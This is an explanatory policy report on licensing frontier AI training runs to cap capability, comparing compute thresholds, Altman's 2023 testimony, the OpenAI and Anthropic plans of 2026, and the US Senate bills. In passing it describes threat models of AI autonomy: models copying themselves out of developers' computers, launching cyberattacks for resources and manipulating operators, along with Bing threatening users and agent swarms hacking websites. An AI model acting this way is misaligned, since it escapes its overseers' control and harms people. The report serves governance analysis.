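# Government licences for training frontier AI models as a way to cap capability

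## What a training licence is and how it could cap capability

A training licence is government permission that a developer must hold before starting a particular training run of an AI model. Between 2023 and 2025, AI developers, US senators and advocacy groups proposed several schemes for licensing frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. Most of these schemes used the licence to make developers adopt safeguards, such as protection against theft and tests for dangerous abilities. A few went further and called for the state to refuse permission for any model above a certain level of capability, whatever precautions its developer offered, which would require much more of the licensing agency.

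Training licences borrow from the regulation of older industries. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a US scheme, uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that bar a firm from selling a product, or in some cases even developing it, until a regulator has seen experimental evidence of its safety and given approval. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates new types of aircraft this way, and the Food and Drug Administration does the same for medicines. Both agencies can base their decisions on test flights of a prototype or trials of a compound, but a company that applies to train a model has no model to test yet.

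### How to count a training run

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed pattern. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months, in a first stage called pre-training. Shorter stages, known as fine-tuning or post-training, then shape the model for use. The result is in effect a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid for the training.

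Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip, which is a number of operations per second. The two relate as distance does to speed. The European Commission (2025) gives the usual formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a law that attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP:

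training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips actually reach. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each would together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. To reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in US proposals, they need 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

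Those numbers are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a separate study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip close to 10^15 operations per second. It dates the first cluster of 100,000 H100s, xAI's in Memphis, to July 2024. The same job at the same utilisation would take nearly six months on the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

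A regulator can check the answer against the model's design. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both calculations, since a wide gap between them could indicate a mistake or a false report.

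Training compute is easy to add up, but there is no agreement on what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and developers repeat it many times. The European Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data with another model. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates that post-training had grown to between 10 and 20% of the total, and they ask whether compute should count twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. The Commission also allows a 30% error in the estimate. These differences matter little if the threshold only decides who files a report, but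 if it decides who is barred from training, a developer near it has a strong incentive to choose the definition that puts it below.

Regulators care about capability and use compute as a proxy for it, mainly because a developer can estimate compute before training, when there are no abilities to test. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Research on scaling laws, the statistical relations between compute and a model's prediction error, finds that models trained with more compute predict more accurately, and more accurate prediction tends to go with broader ability. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider could verify the compute figure without learning the developer's secrets, and that a rule based on compute applies to companies with large budgets but not to small ones.

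The link between compute and capability is loose, though, and has become looser as training methods improve and models do more of their reasoning after training. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) object to feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions, and refusing a licence on compute alone would be such a decision.

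### Licences and milder tools

Governments could license a training run, a finished model or a company. A training licence covers one run and is granted before the run starts. A developer needs a release licence before giving outsiders access to a finished model. A developer licence lets a company build a class of models without seeking approval for each one, much as a licensed bank does not need approval for every loan.

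Ball and Ramakrishnan make the best argument for regulating the company rather than the model. Large firms are more stable than their models, which change every few months, and some dangers, such as a saboteur on the staff or a stolen algorithm, are not tied to any particular model. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, though they leave open what duties should follow and do not ask for a licence. A developer licence does little by itself to cap capability, because it only determines who may train models. Limiting what they train would require a further condition on each training run.

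*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made an early research case for licensing. Its 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread fast through theft, leaks and open release. Its remedies range from voluntary standards, through compulsory reporting and a supervisor with power to fine, up to licences. Unlike a fine, which follows a breach, a licence lets the government check compliance in advance.

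They doubted that a release licence would be enough. Thieves can take a model before its release, and employees and testers use it well before the public does. A developer may also keep a model solely for in-house work. So they suggested licensing development too, with conditions such as good security and a risk assessment before each new run. As precedents, they cited the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the US and the federal programme that requires laboratories to register and submit to inspection before handling the most dangerous pathogens. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the danger.

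Several other tools often travel in the same bills as licences, and it is easy to mistake them for one:

- Registration puts a developer or a model on a government list.
- Notification obliges the developer to tell the government about a run. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, did this for models above 10^26 FLOP.
- An audit brings in an examiner to check the developer's practices against a standard.
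- Liability makes the developer pay for harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, joined liability to compulsory safety plans.

Under none of these does the developer have to wait for a yes.

The EU's regime is closer to a licence than that list suggests. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and may then continue. But the Commission can evaluate the model, order changes, recall it from the market and, from August 2026, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power of recall controls release in practice and is effectively an approval regulator. That is a fair point about release, but it does not apply to training, because the model file still exists after a recall and the developer or a thief can still run it.

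### A threshold is not a ceiling

A threshold is the level of compute or capability above which a rule starts to apply. A ceiling is the level above which no licence is granted, whatever safeguards the applicant offers. In newspaper accounts, "limits on AI" can mean either, and a law can easily set a threshold without a ceiling.

Suppose a country requires a licence for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a company called Larkspur wants to train a model with 3 × 10^26. Larkspur files roughly what *Certified Safe* would require for a "Training Authorization": the model's design and data, a timetable of compute use, predictions of the model's test scores at set points during training, safety measures to match those predictions, and evidence that its data centre is secure enough for a model that powerful. The agency checks the claims and grants the licence. Two years later Larkspur applies to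 use ten times as much compute, with tighter security and more frequent tests, and gets another licence. The agency could have refused either application if the evidence had been poor, but the rules set no limit on a model's size.

If the law also barred licences for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the agency would still approve Larkspur's first application. It would reject the second, for 3 × 10^27 FLOP, for exceeding the limit, without needing to review the safety file.

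Some arrangements fall in between. If an agency demands proof of safety that no developer can supply for models beyond some level of capability, it will refuse to license those models, and the regime will in effect cap capability until a developer submits a persuasive application or the agency becomes more lenient. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a standard against large jumps in capability, which might allow a new model only some multiple of the compute used to train the largest model already known to be safe. That would limit the size of each increase but not how many increases developers could make.

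Most people who want a true ceiling would hold AI near human level while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) give much of the reasoning for this in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, but they do not propose it. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human ability, warn that people could permanently lose control of autonomous systems, and do not know whether technical work can solve the problem in time. They write that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities "until adequate protections are ready". This is a conditional pause, and the paper names no level at which to hold AI. "Near human level" also describes an ability, so someone would have to translate it into FLOP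 or a forecast of test results before an agency could apply it to a model that does not yet exist.

Algorithmic progress also affects thresholds and ceilings differently. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what once took about 1.6 × 10^27. Heim and Koessler explain that a regulator might lower a threshold to keep catching equally capable models, or raise it because it now covers too many small developers and the early models proved harmless. A ceiling meant to keep capability constant has to fall each year by about the same factor as algorithms improve. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that shrinks by formula as models score better on standard tests, and a compute ceiling would need a similar mechanism.

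### What a ceiling requires of the licensing system

A licence that only enforces safeguards can work tolerably well even with gaps, because most developers will pay for a precaution to avoid a fight with the government. A capability ceiling prohibits the product itself, and the developer at the frontier has the most to gain from a gap. For a ceiling to work, five conditions must all hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three.

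1. The agency learns of the run before it starts. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically knows that a run will cross a compute threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, which leaves little time for a review unless the law makes the developer wait. To find runs that nobody declares, they suggest a register of large computing clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and know-your-customer rules, which oblige chip sellers and cloud providers to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. A company that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to report it, so for the largest developers the register and the whistleblowers matter most.

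2. The agency can judge the model beforehand. With a ceiling in FLOP this is a matter of checking a sum. With a ceiling on capability it means forecasting what a run will produce.

3. The agency may lawfully refuse. Its powers have to cover an applicant that has met every safety standard and whose only fault is the expected capability of its model.

4. The agency has the staff and the independence to refuse. Anderljung and colleagues connect the two: a regulator that knows much less than the companies it oversees is more exposed to regulatory capture, the process by which it comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

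5. The refused developer cannot train elsewhere. Anderljung and colleagues hoped to discourage companies from moving by applying the rules to any model that people in the country can use, wherever its developer trained it. That protects a release licence, because companies want the customers. It does much less for a ceiling, since a model trained abroad for the developer's own use, or for sale in other markets, is just as capable as one trained at home.

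## OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency and developers' positions since

Developers put licensing on the political agenda. On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee to consider licensing powerful AI models. He testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

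### What Altman asked for

Altman (2023) made a cautious written request in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggesting that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a certain capability threshold. Registration alone would satisfy this request, but it would not let the government refuse anyone.

Altman was firmer when he spoke at the hearing. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. The agency would hold models to safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent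 auditors would confirm that models met the standards.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the licensing threshold would fall. Altman said compute would be the easiest measure, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model can do. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents.

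Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he had in mind licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. He did not think the models of 2023 needed them. He also asked the senators not to slow down start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

### Conditions or a ceiling

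Altman's answer to a question about a pause makes it fairly clear that his agency would have set conditions for developers to meet. Earlier that spring, thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Senator Josh Hawley asked Altman whether they were right. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length. He cared about audits, red teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model must pass before training. He expected that OpenAI would some day find something it did not understand and have to stop, but so far he saw no reason not to train the next model.

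An agency working on those lines would apply a threshold but no ceiling.

Altman came closest to proposing a ceiling when Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid certain capabilities themselves or only their harmful use. Altman wanted both, including limits on what a deployed model can do. A ban on releasing any model that can design a new pathogen would be a kind of ceiling, but a narrow one. It would cover one ability and apply only at release, so the developer could still train the model, or remove the ability and then release it.

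His plan also did not specify the requirements for training a model. The licence was to cover development as well as release, but the tests he described all need a finished model, so they could only be used to license release. He mentioned standards to pass "before training" without naming any.

### Marcus, Montgomery and the senators

Marcus agreed that developers should need a licence and leaned towards the Food and Drug Administration as a model. Before releasing a system to 100 million people, a company would have to make a safety case, with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. He also wanted the agency to monitor models after release and have the authority to recall them. Marcus had signed the pause letter, but he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally" and would hold back deployment rather than training. In his written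 statement, he cited OpenAI's own remark that independent review before training future systems might become important at some point, and complained that the company had not yet submitted to any.

Montgomery opposed licensing the technology itself. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI that grow stricter as the risk rises. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help assemble a desk or an airplane, and said the rules for those products depend on their use and have little to do with the wrench. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the US needed an agency for AI, she said she did not think so, but allowed that some tools might need a licence. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

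Hirono saw a difficulty with IBM's approach of regulating uses. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its use is hard to predict. The approach poses a more serious problem for anyone who wants to cap capability, because a regulator that looks only at uses has no reason to examine a model, however capable, until someone applies it.

Graham was the keenest supporter of a licence. He argued that nobody in America can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and that AI should have an agency with the same power to put a company out of business. Senator Peter Welch had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the technology and needed an agency to do it. Others had doubts. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover something so vast. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run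 circles" around an agency without its own scientific expertise. Hawley expected the industry to capture the agency, as he thought industries usually do, and preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade.

### Microsoft's version and the opposition

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), nine days after the hearing. It proposed that a new agency license the most capable foundation models, Microsoft's term for large general-purpose models. Licence holders would notify the government before large training runs, assess the risk of dangerous or unexpected abilities, and have internal and outside experts test each model before release. The plan added some of the detail Altman had left out, but notifying the government of a training run is a weaker requirement than getting its permission, and Microsoft named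 no level of capability at which the agency should refuse.

Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that run such models, along with know-your-customer rules for the companies that operate them. This matters for a cap on capability because data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, which makes them far easier to find and inspect than models, and their operators can refuse to host unlicensed models. Microsoft owned many such data centres, so it was proposing regulation of both its models and its data centres, including a rule that smaller hosting companies would find harder to meet.

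Other large firms disagreed. In comments to the Commerce Department in June 2023, Google favoured a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement in which existing regulators would each handle AI in their own field, with central technical guidance. It argued against a single department of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that autumn that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, which a strict release licence could have ended.

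Open-source developers objected most strongly. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, likened a licence for training models to a licence for writing code. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching group fast.ai, gave the fullest argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that models are general-purpose tools and that nobody can guarantee such a tool will never do harm. A regulator who insisted on that guarantee would therefore have to keep full models from the public, leaving a few companies and governments with sole access to a very powerful technology. Howard instead favoured regulating how models are used.

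His argument is stronger against a release licence than it may first appear. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can switch it off if it loses its licence, but a developer who has published the weights cannot, because other people hold copies. The power to withdraw a licence is therefore of little use for open models, and the government would have only one chance to decide correctly, before publication. Altman's exemption for open source helps only while open models stay below the threshold.

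### Altman in 2025

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after the first hearing, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be for the US to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval for AI like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He supported a single, light federal framework instead of fifty sets of state rules.

Cruz's wording invited that answer, since few witnesses would defend heavy-handedness. But Altman had proposed prior approval in 2023, when he said a model should have to pass specific tests before deployment and a developer should hold a licence that the government could revoke. He had also raised the worry behind his new answer that year. When Welch asked him about the perils of an agency, the first he named was slowing American industry so much that China or somebody else made faster progress, a danger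 he gave much more weight by 2025.

### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

A year later, OpenAI moved partly back towards its 2023 position. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal law centred on compulsory government evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that already tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, would run the evaluations. Once CAISI has enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release.

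CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 60 days, and Larkspur, the imaginary company from earlier, submits a model whose biology tests take 90. Larkspur may release it on day 61. If CAISI instead finishes on day 50 and finds that the model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, Larkspur has to publish that finding and say what it did in response, but it may still release the model on day 51.

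In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint of the same title, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. Khan compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule attached. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits would still restrain a developer, and Khan grants that avoiding a single government censor has some value. Neither restraint helps much with the worst cases, since a court can award damages after a catastrophe but cannot undo it. The deadline adds to the problem because the rule is weakest when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension, which seems an easy improvement.

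OpenAI's blueprint would give the government no power to require notice of a training run, approve it or stop it. The blueprint does cover in-house systems, which a release licence misses. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine a developer's most capable in-house systems, its security and its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers, including on "the pace of AI development", but the government would need another law to slow that pace. OpenAI says the pace should be decided by democratic government, not by any single company.

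OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal system is in place. Its statement of the following month, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), presents the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards that national standard.

### Anthropic's framework and the aviation model

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a rival plan eight days after OpenAI's, with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei likens frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly made. He wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test each model above a compute threshold, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed the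 tests.

Until then Anthropic had supported little more than transparency rules for models. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious risks to cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and were sure to revive the accusation that it wanted strict rules to protect its own position.

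The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) is more tentative than the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator to review them. Anthropic recommends all of this outright, along with fines for noncompliance, but presents the power to block a model only as a set of options for lawmakers.

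Under those options, an agency could act on four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models "as deployed", even with their safeguards working.

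The agency could then seek fines, forbid the developer to deploy further models until it had fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict the use of models already on the market. Anthropic also suggests that lawmakers could limit the agency's power by making it go to court for each of these remedies and by forbidding it to act on its own judgement of a model's risk. The second limit would prevent the agency from stopping a model that its own staff thought dangerous if both the developer and the evaluator had passed it.

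This is weaker than the approval regulation that governs aircraft, because a developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys it but need not wait for anyone's consent. The fourth ground also refers to models in deployment, so on a literal reading the agency might be unable to act against a dangerous model until it was deployed, unless the developer was already using it in-house. Amodei plainly intends something stronger in his essay, and a legislator who shares that intention would need to add a requirement that developers wait for consent before deployment.

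The table sets out the powers that each proposal would give the government.

| Power | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse permission to train | Yes, through a licence for development | No | No |
| Make the developer wait before release | Yes, until the model passes set tests | Yes, until CAISI finishes or the deadline passes | No |
| Stop a release | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the licence | No | Optional, on the listed grounds |
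| Restrict a model already in use | Not specified | No | Optional, in extreme cases |

Anthropic would let the government do more to control release than OpenAI would, at least if lawmakers adopted the options. Both companies ask for less control over training than Altman did in 2023. Either plan would let a developer train a model of any size, keep it and, subject to reporting and outside review, use it for its own research. That matters more in 2026 than in 2023 because both companies now say that AI is speeding up AI development, and a model can do that work without being released to customers. The agency Anthropic proposes might be able to restrict such internal use, since the framework sometimes counts it as deployment, but the list of remedies does not make clear whether it could.

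Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, become less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He does not say what those measures would be or whether they would apply to training. For now, he advises regulating the dangers already emerging and preparing to move faster when new ones appear.

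## The US Senate proposals of 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman in May 2023, published their own licensing plan less than four months later. By September 2025 senators had produced three more texts on frontier models. Two of the four are short outlines and two are full bills. Congress has passed none of them.

Two groups of senators wrote the proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote an outline in September 2023 and a bill, S.2938, in September 2025. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote an outline in April 2024 and, with Maggie Hassan, turned it into a bill, S.5616, that December. The Romney group worried almost entirely about terrorists and hostile states. Blumenthal and Hawley listed many more harms, including, by 2025, AI systems that escape human control.

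### Blumenthal and Hawley's licence for companies, September 2023

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, begins with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. A company would have to register with this body if it developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

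The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, and sets no compute threshold. Many other developers caught up with GPT-4 over the next two years, so a licence pegged to that level would soon have covered far more companies than the few at the frontier. The framework also sets no ceiling.

The framework proposes a developer licence, since the company holds it. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the plan would restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies. On that reading, which is the natural one, a company without a licence could not train such a model. But the framework does not specify when a company must have its licence, and it mixes registration with licensing, much as Altman's written testimony did. A lenient drafter could have turned it into a duty to register some time before release.

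To keep a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and presumably refuse a company that neglected one of these. These conditions concern how a company works but leave open what happens when a test goes badly. A developer could find that its model can help someone build a weapon, record the finding and still meet the testing condition. To stop that model, the body would need a further rule on what counts as failing.

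The framework sets no fines or prison terms. It relies on liability, which the oversight body and possibly state attorneys general would enforce, and people harmed by a model could also sue. At the May hearing, Hawley had preferred lawsuits to an agency that the industry might capture. The framework includes both lawsuits and an agency, with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff.

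The Hawley-Blumenthal framework had some support from the industry. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). The Center, a Washington advocacy group, also endorsed licences for models like GPT-4. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, but the year ended without one. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal in September 2024 in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

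### The Romney group's licence before release, April 2024

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a narrower plan in April 2024. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* addresses only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. In a press release, Reed's office described the models the framework would cover as "still yet to be developed".

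The proposal would apply to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if the model was general-purpose or its developer intended it for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold. A model built solely to forecast the weather would not be covered, however large it was. The government would review the threshold regularly.

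The framework works at three stages:

- Hardware: companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would report big purchases or heavy use and check who their customers are.
- Development: a developer would notify the overseer before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four dangers and protect the model from theft.
- Deployment: a developer would need to pass an evaluation and obtain a licence before release.

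The framework requires developers to get permission only at the last stage. Before training, they must notify the overseer, but they may then begin because the overseer has no power to object.

The release licence would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open publication, and a riskier one for release to vetted customers or limited public use. The evaluation "would only consider" whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four dangers, so an official could not refuse a licence because a model was too capable in general or had deceived its testers. The framework specifies no penalties. It suggests four possible overseers without choosing one: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies modelled on the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

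### MIRI's objection about loss of control

The senators invited comments until 17 May 2024. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote to Romney's office that the framework was an excellent first step but covered only half of the problem. MIRI said it dealt with people who misuse a model but not with a model that does harm even when its users are careful and mean well, which MIRI called risk from model autonomy. MIRI's examples were a model that launches a cyberattack to obtain more resources, one that copies itself out of the developer's computers, and one that manipulates its operators in pursuit of its own goals.

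Only thieves and rogue employees can misuse a model before its developer releases it, so a check before release comes early enough to stop most misuse. But a model could act against its makers during training or while staff test it. MIRI therefore wanted developers to evaluate models for autonomy during development as well as before deployment.

MIRI could offer only thin evidence in 2024. Its main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users the year before, and MIRI conceded that the harm was minor. The evidence has since grown. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" in a letter to congressional leaders (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

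A harder problem for the proposal was that nobody knew how to do the tests well, as MIRI admitted. Experts test for misuse by listing the most dangerous things a person might attempt and checking whether the model helps. To test for autonomy, they would have to establish everything the model can do, and there is no settled science for drawing out a model's full abilities. MIRI took this as a reason to do the research before models become more capable. A sceptical senator could equally have concluded that an agency should not refuse licences based on tests that do not yet work.

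MIRI also expected the compute threshold to become outdated as algorithms improve. By its figures, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. It wanted the regulator to have the authority to change the threshold quickly, but neither of the later bills grants that authority. Under S.5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. Under S.2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. Both bills keep the threshold at 10^26 operations. At MIRI's rate, by September 2025, when Hawley introduced S.2938, a developer could have matched a 10^26 model of October 2023 with roughly 1.4 × 10^25 operations, about a seventh of the bill's threshold.

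Developers often fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this quickly and cheaply, so MIRI advised treating an open model as if it had no such training. MIRI did not spell out what this would mean for the tiered licence. If the overseer followed the advice, most of the safeguards a developer could offer would not count towards a licence for open publication, and the decision would depend largely on what the underlying model can do. A model with enough knowledge of pathogens could never be published openly, however well its developer had taught it to refuse. This is the closest that any of the four Senate texts comes to a capability ceiling, but it would limit only publication of the weights. The developer could still train the model and sell access to it.

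MIRI asked for evaluations, outside audits and better security during development, but not for a requirement that developers get permission before training. These measures would give the government more information about a training run but no power to refuse one.

### S.5616 and the power to prohibit deployment, December 2024

The Romney group introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the Senate on 19 December 2024. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official and with an authorised budget of $50 million. It drops the licence but keeps the April threshold of 10^26 operations and the focus on weapons and cyberattacks, adding radiological weapons to the list.

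In its place the bill has this procedure:

1. The office designs a test of whether a model increases the risk of an attack above a baseline. The baseline is what a person could do without access to any such model.
2. The developer runs the test on its own model and sends the office the results, with written notice that it wants to deploy.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It can demand further material from the developer.
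4. If the office finds that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, it may prohibit deployment. It has to tell the developer within five days of finishing the review, and explain why.
5. The developer may ask for a second review, which takes up to 90 days, and may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has another 90.

A developer that failed at every stage would learn the outcome after about nine months. Perhaps more often, a developer would hear nothing, because both the review and the prohibition are optional. The April outline barred release until an official approved the model, whereas the bill lets a developer that has filed its results go ahead unless an official prohibits it. The bill does not expressly require the developer to wait while the office decides, although the office could probably add that requirement by regulation.

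The prison term of up to 10 years applies only to someone who knowingly deploys a model after the office has prohibited it. A developer that never notifies the office has not deployed a prohibited model, so it risks only a court order and the civil fine of up to $1 million a day. That fine comes to at most $365 million a year, which the largest AI companies could pay.

The bill does not include MIRI's main recommendation. The office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It would study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress every two years, but it could not use its findings to prohibit a model. The bill also does not require the outside audits that MIRI wanted. The developer would test its own model, and the office would assess the results.

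#### How the definitions exclude training and in-house use

The office can prohibit only the deployment of a model, which means releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company that trains a model and keeps it on its own servers for its own staff has not deployed it. The office therefore could not stop the company from training the model, or from using it to run experiments, write software or design the next model.

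A covered model must also be "accessible to users in the United States". This brings in foreign models that Americans can use, which was probably the purpose, but it also makes the bill's rules on training uncertain. S.5616 requires a developer to follow the office's standards for reducing the listed risks "during the development and training" of a covered model, along with security standards against theft. It defines a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. But nobody can access a model halfway through training, so on a literal reading it is not yet a covered model and its maker has no duties.

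A court might avoid that result by asking what the developer intended. If the company planned to sell the model to Americans, the court could treat it as covered from the start. A company that planned to keep the model to itself would have the best case for exemption, but it could still lose because its American staff are arguably users in the United States. It would then have to follow the standards for training and security. The office would still have no power over how the company used the model, because in-house use is not deployment.

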